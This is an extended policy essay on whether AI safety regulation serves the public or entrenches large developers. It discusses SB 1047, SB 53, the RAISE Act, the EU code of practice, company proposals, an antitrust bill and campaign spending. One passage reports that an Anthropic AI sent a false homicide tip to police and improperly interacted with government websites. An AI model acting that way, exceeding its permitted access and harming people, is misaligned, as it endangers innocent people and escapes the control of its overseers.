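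Stix and Maas wrote about two groups of scholars, one studying harms that AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms, and the other worried about far more advanced systems. Both groups might support limits on military AI or on disinformation, for different reasons. Stix and Maas thought a united community would have more influence, and pointed to the scientists whose joint opposition to missile defences helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

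They acknowledged that such an agreement can be brittle, because people who never discussed their reasons can't predict which new question will divide them. It is also a stopgap, and settling early on one policy may cut short the conversation that would have led both sides to a better one. If its drafters are careless, they may agree only on a vague principle that leads to no action, such as that developers should be responsible.

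Mowshowitz, who writes about AI from a safety advocate's point of view, is an example of this arrangement. He supports Amodei's positions on state laws and liability, but he rejects the belief behind Amodei's essay that careful work by a well-run company can make the risks very small. He calls even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". The two can support the same bill as long as they don't have to agree on how much safety is enough.

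Stix and Maas were writing about scholars, who disagree about what is true or what matters most. Evidence may bring them together. A company also considers its revenue, which can change in a week when a competitor releases a better model. The agreement may then break for reasons unrelated to AI risk, and the company's allies may be the last to learn of it.

A company is also the party that the rule will bind, and it usually knows better than its allies whether the rule will force it to change anything. Vagueness is therefore more dangerous here than among scholars, who only waste some time if they agree on an empty principle. When a company and a campaign group agree on one, somebody still has to write the details, and the company has more lawyers and engineers to do it. In Yandle's account, the bootleggers also cared more about the details than the Baptists did.

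On 30 November 2026, hours after Amodei published his outline, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. In Parekh's comparison, Amodei wants Congress to act and an agency that can stop a training run, whereas the OpenAI essay includes no government role, waiting period or enforcement. Both companies favour a slower pace, but they would probably disagree over the first draft of a bill.

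Stix and Maas hoped that cooperation would stop policymakers from treating researchers as just another interest group. An alliance with a company may have the opposite effect, since a lawmaker who knows that the company paid for testimony may discount even the honest parts. Stix and Maas's remedy for vagueness still applies, which is to tie the agreement to a concrete policy, such as a certification scheme with named tests. If a company is involved, it would also help to set a date when the agreement expires unless everyone renews it, so that any change in interests becomes visible.

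### Denying the harm and accepting it

Defenders of the alliance disagree about how it affects those outside it, and some deny that it does much harm. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly stressed that regulation should put fewer hurdles in front of smaller companies that don't work at the frontier, and his June proposal covers only models above a compute threshold. If the threshold holds, that is a good reply to the complaint that small firms pay more, but not to the complaint that they lose access to other people's models.

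Others admit the harm but think it is worth bearing. Anderljung and colleagues called open release an important public good that lowers the cost of advanced AI and lets academics study models they could not otherwise work with. They would still keep potentially dangerous models closed until somebody has shown that release is safe. They compared this to security researchers keeping quiet about a software flaw until the company has fixed it. The comparison makes the policy look somewhat better than it is, because a software company can usually fix a flaw in weeks or months, while nobody knows when, if ever, a model that can help design a pathogen becomes safe to publish.

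Some people who defend working with the largest companies deny that the rules harm small firms, and evidence about those firms' costs can refute them. Those who accept the harm have to show that the rule reduces the danger. If a rule lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by one in ten thousand, it saves a hundred lives on average, which is a lot to weigh against the costs to some start-ups and laboratories. But if the rule only moves the dangerous work to another country, it imposes those costs without reducing the danger.

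## The view that both sides leave out the public

Defenders of the alliance and critics such as Sacks weigh much the same things, a lower risk of disaster against the burden on some start-ups and laboratories, and reach different conclusions. A third group wants strong rules, in some cases stronger than Amodei's, but objects to who writes them. These critics care about compliance costs for small firms, but they care more that a few executives and officials choose the subject of the law. Before anyone asks whether a compute threshold is fair to start-ups, someone has already decided that the law will deal with catastrophes caused by large models and leave layoffs, surveillance and children's chatbots for later.

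Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that a technical idea of risk can settle which harms the rules cover before anybody debates the question. Experts tend to treat risk as a property of the model, which they can name, measure and reduce. An engineer can test whether a model will help somebody grow a dangerous virus, but no test of the model will show whether a warehouse will use it to set a pace that injures people. The warehouse injuries therefore tend to be left out, though they may be just as easy to foresee.

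### From asking for rules to resisting them

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, described in 2025 how companies moved from asking for regulation to fighting it. In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made the largest companies document and review a narrow class of advanced models. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then told the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that it wasn't certain. The governor vetoed it. AI Now concludes that the companies' support for guardrails was superficial and disappeared once political power shifted towards deregulation.

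AI Now also blames safety advocates. It argues that fears of extinction often drew attention away from existing harms and from laws that officials could have enforced immediately. Most safety work was voluntary and led by industry. For instance, the British and American safety institutes developed testing standards with companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic.

AI Now's account seems right about OpenAI. It is less convincing about safety advocates, because many of them campaigned for SB 1047 and lost. If they had controlled the agenda as firmly as AI Now suggests, the bill would probably have become law.

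The companies have since changed direction again. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the US government had intervened twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models just before the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published their plans in the summer of 2026. A company may prefer a predictable rule to a surprise order. The models had also become more dangerous, which is how Amodei explains the change. The timing fits both explanations.

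On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and that no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body. Austin (2026) writes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that they modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Unlike FINRA, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the new body would answer to nobody outside the industry.

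Austin cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. So the public doesn't seem to want weaker rules than safety advocates do, but it has different priorities. The Seismic Foundation, a group of former marketers who now work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk last among their worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

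### Karpf on who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, responded within days to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects that Amodei keeps asking for the kind of regulation that helps Anthropic, such as requiring everyone to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

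Karpf's most detailed argument concerns the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that supervisors have power in a bank only because the government requires the bank to admit them and can fine it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has repeatedly seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that an evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth of that, about $80,000, will eventually apply for a job at the company. If somebody matches the salary, he writes, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. He expects the result to resemble the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

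Amodei's November outline addresses part of this, because he now wants Congress to require companies to admit embedded evaluators. Such a law wouldn't easily close the $320,000 gap in pay, though. Karpf's preferred remedy would face the same problem. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could use its existing powers much more aggressively. It would have to hire people who understand frontier models, and the companies could hire them away.

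### What five company proposals omit

In November 2026 Pielemeier and colleagues compared the policy statements of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on slowing development, the duties of developers, and cooperation between governments. They found varied proposals but no clear rules. They considered the most urgent need to be governance that includes people outside the companies, rests on human rights, and states plainly who is responsible and who pays when something goes wrong. The companies' plans mostly concern dealings with governments and auditors. Two of the plans would protect whistleblowers across the industry, but the comparison lists no role for users, workers in other industries, or communities around data centres.

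The omissions vary by company. OpenAI and Google address a broader set of risks than the others, and OpenAI would have US states take the lead on child safety, energy and education. Microsoft's statement also dates from 2023, so the comparison is between one three-year-old document and four newer ones.

Pielemeier and colleagues did this work for MAP-AI, a project led by a university centre in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, a human-rights organisation. In October the project had published an open letter whose signatories came mostly from outside the rich countries. The signatories welcomed the warnings of AI companies' leaders and employees, but wanted these to reinforce older complaints about biased outputs, exploited data workers, surveillance, environmental damage and unlawful military use. MAP-AI (2026) also recommended that governments, even when they feel rushed, make AI law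 through open processes that closely involve people from outside the companies. Its reasons included the dangers of industry capture and government abuse.

The outsiders are partly responsible for being badly organised. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares the MAP-AI letter, which had 84 signatories, with three others from the same few months. One was a July appeal to the US government by 1,386 employees of frontier companies. The other two, from a network of evaluators and from researchers at two American think tanks, were about independent testing. All four groups wanted independent oversight, yet they worked separately and few people signed more than one letter. Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, so one of the letters he compared came from his own project.

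### An alliance without the companies

Some safety advocates have looked for allies to replace the companies. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had earlier worked with company leaders. Its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles for AI research, which Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind endorsed.

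In January 2026 the institute brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans, among them church leaders, union representatives, conservative academics, and activists who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. They didn't know who else was coming until they walked in, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026). The group ratified a statement that participants in earlier workshops had drafted. At least 94 percent of those present approved each of its positions.

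The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that this was deliberate. She had seen corporate interests dominate other conferences on AI and society through their size, influence and money. Another reason was that the institute's former colleagues now ran large companies. Anthony Aguirre, one of its founders, said that they were racing each other towards human-level AI and putting shareholders ahead of safety.

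The result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has 33 principles. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They want independent reviewers with the power to stop highly autonomous systems before development begins, which is close to licensing. Developers would be liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, and executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm. Companies would have to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. One principle would deny AI companies "undue influence over rules that govern them".

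The signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. By late 2026 more than 900 people and 313 organisations had signed. The institute had kept executives out of the drafting but allowed them to sign. One who did was Mustafa Suleyman, who in late 2025 was running Microsoft's AI division and had just launched a superintelligence team there (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). His signature is a little odd because one of the principles is headed "No Superintelligence Race", and it may show how loosely people can read the text.

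The labour movement wanted more about work. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, added a statement that workers must be involved in deciding when and how companies develop and deploy AI. It asked for stronger bargaining rights and a voice for workers inside AI research.

Small developers don't appear to have taken part either. The declaration opposes monopolies that harm entrepreneurs, but none of its principles on review or liability exempts small companies or open-weight developers. A two-person firm could reasonably fear the declaration as much as the licence Altman proposed.

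### Vague demands and a narrow movement

People who agree on little else can usually agree that humans should stay in charge. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* commits its signatories only to "the spirit of" its principles. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80 percent of likely voters chose human control with strong oversight, against 10 percent for fast, lightly regulated AI. But the poll offered people pairs of opposing statements, and few will choose "lightly regulated" when the alternative is keeping humans in charge. A poll that asked what people would give up for oversight would be more informative. Some of the declaration's principles are much more definite, such as the labelling rule and the ban on legal personhood for AI, which a legislature could turn into a statute without much interpretation.

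A broad alliance can also split quickly. Humans First, a cross-party group, met in New York in March 2026 with a Bannon associate and an organiser from the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later it announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. The declaration's supporters have stayed more united so far. Aguirre has helped found a Pro-Human AI Coalition of more than 50 organisations, which plans to coordinate state, federal and international policy. That work will make it harder to avoid disagreements that the declaration could leave out.

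Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that safety advocates shouldn't build a mass movement. He says useful safety policy changes as the technology does, while a movement holds its members together with fixed demands and treats a change of demand as betrayal. If people had marched for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, he writes, their demand would now be basically unworkable. He adds that progress would be hard to see, because nobody can measure a fall in extinction risk the way road safety campaigners can count deaths. He expects members to shift their attention to jobs, the environment or general anger at technology companies, and politicians to satisfy them with laws that do little to prevent catastrophe.

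Leicht also fears that organised support would look fake. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thinks this happened because the opposition was plainly genuine, and that the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it if safety funders had built it. He prefers narrow groups with a real constituency, such as artists on copyright, unions on work, or the youth organisation Encode on sexual images of children.

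Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that safety work "has excluded the public by design". For years researchers, executives and policymakers talked privately, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. The fear was reasonable, because Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the subject helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But the silence left room for others, including a pro-AI political fund that reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy, who headed the left-wing side of Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will legislate anyway and that organised constituencies will shape the result. The people least represented in the field are those already living with AI's effects, such as content moderators in Nairobi and women whom strangers have humiliated with fake images.

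Humans First is decent evidence for Leicht's prediction that a movement will drift. Whether drift is a failure depends on who is judging. If jobs took over the movement, someone who cares only about extinction would say it had been captured, while a union member who joined because of jobs would say it represented them.

The disagreement about expertise applies to only some AI rules. Leicht told Transformer that there is a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and that he has no solution. The gap matters a great deal for some questions, since people who have never worked with pathogens can't design a test for whether a model helps to make one. But nobody needs to understand how models are trained to say that a person dismissed by software should be able to find out why. Asking the public directly has also become easier. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*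 proposes asking hundreds of millions of people through the chatbots they already use. The companies would then be running the consultation about their own regulation, so someone else would have to write the questions and count the answers.

### Harms that a fair rule could still miss

A law could exempt every company below a high revenue limit and require the rest to test their models for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, then report the results to a government office. That would answer most of Gomez's and Howard's complaints about small firms. The critics in this third group would still predict that the law would do nothing for a call-centre worker who lost a job to AI, a town facing higher electricity bills because of a data centre, or a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm. Readers can test this prediction by checking which harms a law names, who receives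 the reports, and who is allowed to complain or sue.

An omission proves little if another law already covers the harm. Employment, consumer and discrimination law apply to companies that use AI, and a statute about catastrophes doesn't have to repeat them. AI Now makes the more serious claim that attention to catastrophe delayed action on everything else. This is hard to test in Washington, because AI Now itself reports that Congress made almost no progress on AI legislation of any kind in those years. The states may offer a better comparison. If AI Now is right, states that spent their time on catastrophic risk should have passed fewer protections for workers and users than similar states that didn't.

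## Who has written the rules, and which companies wanted them

Bills test the capture theory better than speeches do, because a bill specifies which developers it would bind, and each of them has to support it, oppose it or ask for changes. Since 2023, incumbents have occasionally backed provisions that would burden smaller firms, as the theory predicts. More often, the largest companies have tried to weaken rules, and they have rarely agreed with one another.

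### Licensing in the Senate

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman asked for a licensing agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified alongside him, opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the hearing. They also heard from Amodei and from academics such as Yoshua Bengio before publishing a short framework for legislation in September. It proposed that an independent body license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and that people harmed by AI be able to sue. Brad Smith of Microsoft endorsed the framework within days.

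Microsoft had already published its own plan. As Pielemeier and colleagues summarise it, a new regulator would license the release of powerful models and the data centres that train them. Microsoft, which owns one of the world's largest cloud businesses, could have borne the cost of a data-centre licence far more easily than a small hosting company, and a developer without its own data centre would have had to rent from a licence holder. This is the closest example in the record to the control over entry that Stigler described. But a cautious engineer might propose the same thing, since a dangerous training run is easiest to notice at a data centre.

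Congress enacted neither plan. In 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models before release, but Congress has not passed that either.

OpenAI had taken a different position in Europe. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the European Commission in 2022, arguing that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk under the planned AI Act. Howard makes much the same argument on behalf of small developers, so it is hard to describe OpenAI's lobbying as an attempt to shut them out.

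### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the best single test, because the 2024 bill would have bound almost nobody except a few very rich developers. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it with three co-sponsoring organisations. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an openly partisan history of the bill, based on accounts from its anonymous supporters. Two of the co-sponsors cared mainly about safety: the Center for AI Safety, founded by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. The third, Economic Security Project Action, is a progressive nonprofit whose main concern was not safety. It wants people to share AI's benefits broadly, and it contributed CalCompute, the provision that would have helped outsiders most directly. CalCompute would have been a public computing cluster where academics and others could train models without asking investors for money.

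OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, and Elon Musk's xAI supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and came around to the bill after Wiener made many of them. The August 2024 amendments dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened, which made the bill less burdensome for every company it covered, including Anthropic. This looks like the defensive drafting that R Street describes. Another amendment responded to complaints from open-weight developers by protecting people who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model.

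Astral Codex Ten argues that the opposition of three of the biggest companies proved the critics "exactly wrong" about regulatory capture. That goes a little too far. Their opposition shows that they did not expect to gain from this bill, but they might have welcomed one that applied to their rivals too. Musk's support is also hard to interpret. He has worried about AI for many years, Hendrycks advised xAI on safety, and xAI was then trying to catch up with the companies that opposed the bill.

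Small companies and incumbents were mostly on the same side against SB 1047. Andreessen's firm ran the loudest campaign against the bill, joined by start-up investors and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who represents San Francisco. If incumbents had designed the bill to protect themselves, they would hardly have spent the summer fighting it alongside the start-ups it was supposed to hurt.

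Opponents released a poll with heavily slanted wording. When people from both sides agreed on a fairer question, Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25. It passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. A law that met this objection would have been much worse for small developers. Astral Codex Ten doubts that anybody really held this view and suspects that Ron Conway, an investor and major Newsom donor who reportedly lobbied against the bill, influenced the veto. The suspicion is plausible, but the blog offers no document to confirm it.

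### The two state laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom appointed advisers to study the subject. The first he named was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had written against SB 1047 and whose start-up had money from Andreessen's firm, which also opposed the bill. She and two colleagues led a report in June 2025 that recommended transparency, and Wiener used it in writing a second bill, SB 53. Encode and Economic Security Project Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, sponsored SB 53 too.

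SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. In early September 2025 legislators removed a provision that would have required outside audits from 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they complied with the European code of practice or had an agreement with federal testers. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto, and it has applied since January 2026.

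New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Large companies would have had to submit risk disclosures and safety assessments or face fines of up to $30 million, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. *TechCrunch* reported that she had proposed the changes after lobbying from the technology industry. The changes removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the final law, which takes effect in January 2027.

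The provisions that legislators removed, audits in California and the release ban in New York, would have applied only to the richest developers, so small firms gained nothing from the removal.

The White House meanwhile tried to override state AI laws. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Sacks led a late push, backed by Republican leaders, to add a provision to the annual defence bill that would have halted state efforts to hold companies accountable for harm from AI products. Republicans dropped it, and President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Less than a year later, Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking an approval process that would replace product liability. His own provision would also have shielded them from some claims, but without an approval process that could keep newcomers out.

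### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also manage systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, consulting about a thousand participants.

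Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model developers had better access to the drafters. The developers attended separate workshops with the drafters, while most other participants could do little more than send comments and vote on questions in large online meetings. The AI Act itself encouraged this difference by allowing the AI Office to invite model developers to take part in drawing up a code, while providing that civil society, academics and companies that build on others' models may "support the process".

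The code's third draft, in March 2025, moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every covered developer had to assess to a list of optional ones. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The change reduced what the code required of developers, but the workshops may not have caused it, because the drafters also had to decide what the Act meant by a systemic risk.

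OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the finished code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties. Two smaller rivals, Cohere and the French company Mistral, also signed, so they evidently did not see the code as a way to shut them out. However, Mistral's chief executive had joined other European executives that month in asking for a two-year pause on parts of the Act. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by 1 September.

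### What the companies ask for now

Pielemeier and colleagues' comparison of company policy statements shows what each company would let the government do. The companies differ mainly on who checks a model and whether officials could keep it off the market.

| Company | Who would check a model | Could officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency, with independent assessors, some of them assigned at random | Yes |
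| OpenAI | The existing federal testing centre, plus independent auditors | The plan leaves this open |
| Google | A new industry-funded body, FARO, plus established audit firms | No; developers certify their own models |
| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator, with outside testing as part of licensing | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| Meta | The government, which would receive partly trained models and the help of company staff | No |

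Google's FARO (the Federal AI Regulation Organization) is the plan that most resembles an industry writing its own regulation. Google describes FARO's approval as certification, so officials would have no general discretion to block a release. Developers would certify only models that are "significantly more capable", and the effect on newcomers depends on the baseline. If it is the best model on the market, newcomers could catch up with the leaders without certifying anything, but if it is the company's own last model, a start-up's first serious product might need certification. A flat fee would also burden small firms more than a charge based on sales.

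But in July 2026, Google also joined a statement endorsing open-weight models. A company that wanted to use safety rules to remove cheap competition would have had good reason to stay silent.

Anthropic's June 2026 plan is the strictest that a leading company has offered recently. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the plan went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that Anthropic would be accused of trying to lock in its dominance. The plan is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives either way. A company risks little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass soon, but one that only wanted protection from rivals would probably have asked for something easier to get.

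Meta opposes nearly all of this. Mark Zuckerberg warned that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead, and the company's plan does not mention outside audits. OpenAI, which had opposed California's bill only two years earlier, wants every state to require audits, a public safety framework and incident reporting. It calls this approach "reverse federalism," in which state laws would serve as a bridge to a national standard.

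The White House accord now in place is looser than any of these plans except perhaps Meta's. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, but no small developer did, and neither did Microsoft. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight, and a vague reference to future laws. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

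Within three weeks the administration sounded less relaxed. Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police and had improperly interacted with government websites. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the White House then told AI companies that reporting security incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional". However, no new statute backs the demand.

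A voluntary accord cannot bar a start-up from the market, but the private standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning might do so indirectly if customers or insurers started requiring its approval. Mills reports that the companies expect to launch it by early 2027 and that critics fear it will leave out open-source developers.

### The antitrust exemption

In July 2026, safety groups and at least one established AI company backed the same bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would loosen antitrust law by exempting some cooperation between AI companies. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff and Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced it with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. Latta had offered a similar exemption in June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

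The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, developed a proposal on the subject in 2025 and gave the bill's sponsors its views. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security, 2026) makes the institute's case. It calls for American companies to work together against distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another developer's model. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, testified that antitrust worries had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. These worries could also deter companies from jointly delaying a release to give the government more than the 30 days of voluntary review that a recent executive order suggested. Any company that waited alone would fall behind its competitors.

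The Justice Department had given them some reason to worry. In 2024 it and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In April 2026 the acting head of the department's antitrust division said companies should not be "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

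The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that share information about serious AI dangers, such as help with biological weapons, theft by China or loss of control. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those dangers, provided that the companies first told the Justice Department in writing. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively for safety, with no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action serving another purpose. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that broke antitrust law if the companies failed to prove this, or if the agreement seemed likely to make AI riskier overall.

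Those are real safeguards, and Just Security concludes that they make abuse highly unlikely. But a small competitor would worry that the clause ruling out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts applies only to sharing information, not to agreements to delay. Holding back products is a classic way to keep prices up, and the companies would have to rely on their safety purpose to justify such an agreement. The written notices would also be secret and exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so a start-up that suspected a deal might have to sue before it could learn what the deal contained.

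Just Security points out that the exemption would also cover smaller developers, which can least afford lengthy legal reviews before cooperating. In practice, though, the existing place for such cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are all very large: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, names the forum among the bodies through which companies could coordinate.

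Google is the only frontier developer among the endorsers listed in the same press release. The others include the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Encode, which both worked on SB 1047, and the Future of Life Institute, which had kept AI companies out of its New Orleans meeting six months earlier. Two trade associations, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Association for Competitive Technology, are also on the list.

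The bill's prospects worsened after Amodei publicly asked for a waiver in September. Gold (2026) reported that month in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' wider request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's headline. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

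### The bargain that safety groups refused

The most ambitious federal proposal of 2026 was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented it, and both also co-sponsored the antitrust bill. Under the draft, Congress would adopt a national version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, make it easier to enforce, and fund the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, federal law would displace many state laws on AI development, a change known as preemption that the industry had wanted for years.

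The leading safety groups rejected the draft, some of them fiercely. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes an ad campaign against Trahan by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The ads linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. None mentioned what the draft would do for safety. Leicht liked the draft, and he thinks the groups are betting that a better deal will come if they wait, and that they need allies in unions and child-safety campaigns, who would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk.

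Trahan defended the draft as a way to establish "real accountability for the most powerful frontier systems" and said she was open to changes, ArcaMax reports. Leicht thought the draft had little chance of passing in any case, and Congress has not enacted it.

This episode doesn't fit the simplest version of the capture story well. Americans for Responsible Innovation is connected to Public First, a political network that Anthropic has funded. If Anthropic were using safety advocates to win a single federal rule on its own terms, an allied group would not have attacked a bill that offered one. Anthropic itself opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal. Preemption is not obviously bad for small firms, since it would spare them the fixed cost of complying with many state laws, although the frontier safety laws mostly don't apply to them.

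### Campaign money

Campaign money is the most direct evidence of which rules wealthy people will pay for. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation, announced more than $100 million in commitments when it launched in August 2025. Its early backers included Andreessen's firm, Ron Conway, Joe Lonsdale, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. On the other side, Public First set out to raise about $50 million, and Anthropic gave it $20 million that month.

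By those early figures, the opponents of strict rules had about three times as much money. The figures mix commitments, budgets and targets, and date from well before the election. The funds' final spending is in their filings with the Federal Election Commission.

Lonsdale complained in September about money going to groups that want stricter rules, though he had backed the largest fund on the other side. Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's November essay on limiting AI's capabilities, yet he had helped to start a fund that campaigned against an author of New York's safety law.

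That author was Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City. Both networks spent heavily on the race, Public First to elect him and Leading the Future to stop him. Leicht puts the spending at $19 million. Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won. Leicht notes that the fight raised Bores's profile and that nobody has a very compelling account of what the money achieved. He does see one effect in Congress, where leaders now encourage members to avoid taking any position on AI. That silence favours whichever side prefers no law, so industry spending could succeed even when the candidates it supports lose.

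### How insiders think companies get their way

Most corporate influence happens before anybody votes or donates. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about industry influence in the United States. They counted how many interviewees mentioned each channel:

- 15 mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials consider at all.
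- 13 mentioned advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying.
- 10 mentioned academic capture, for instance through research funding.
- 9 mentioned information management, or control over what officials know.
- 7 mentioned cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to prestigious companies.
- 7 mentioned media capture.

The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals over others. Their concern is closer to AI Now's complaint than to Andreessen's, and closer to what happened in California and New York than to a licensing cartel.

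The numbers measure how often a channel came to mind, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Agenda-setting came out ahead, which is interesting because lobbying leaves public traces and a quiet conversation about priorities does not. But the 17 interviewees work in the same small field, read the same news and may repeat one another's stories. Interviews cannot show what a bill would have contained if a company had stayed away, or whether an official who agreed with a company was persuaded or already thought so. The study also predates SB 1047's veto and everything since, including the period when some companies began to ask for stricter rules again.

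### Which companies fit the theory

Capture theory makes two predictions that people often treat as one. Companies might use rules to keep rivals out, as Stigler thought, or use their influence to keep rules weak.

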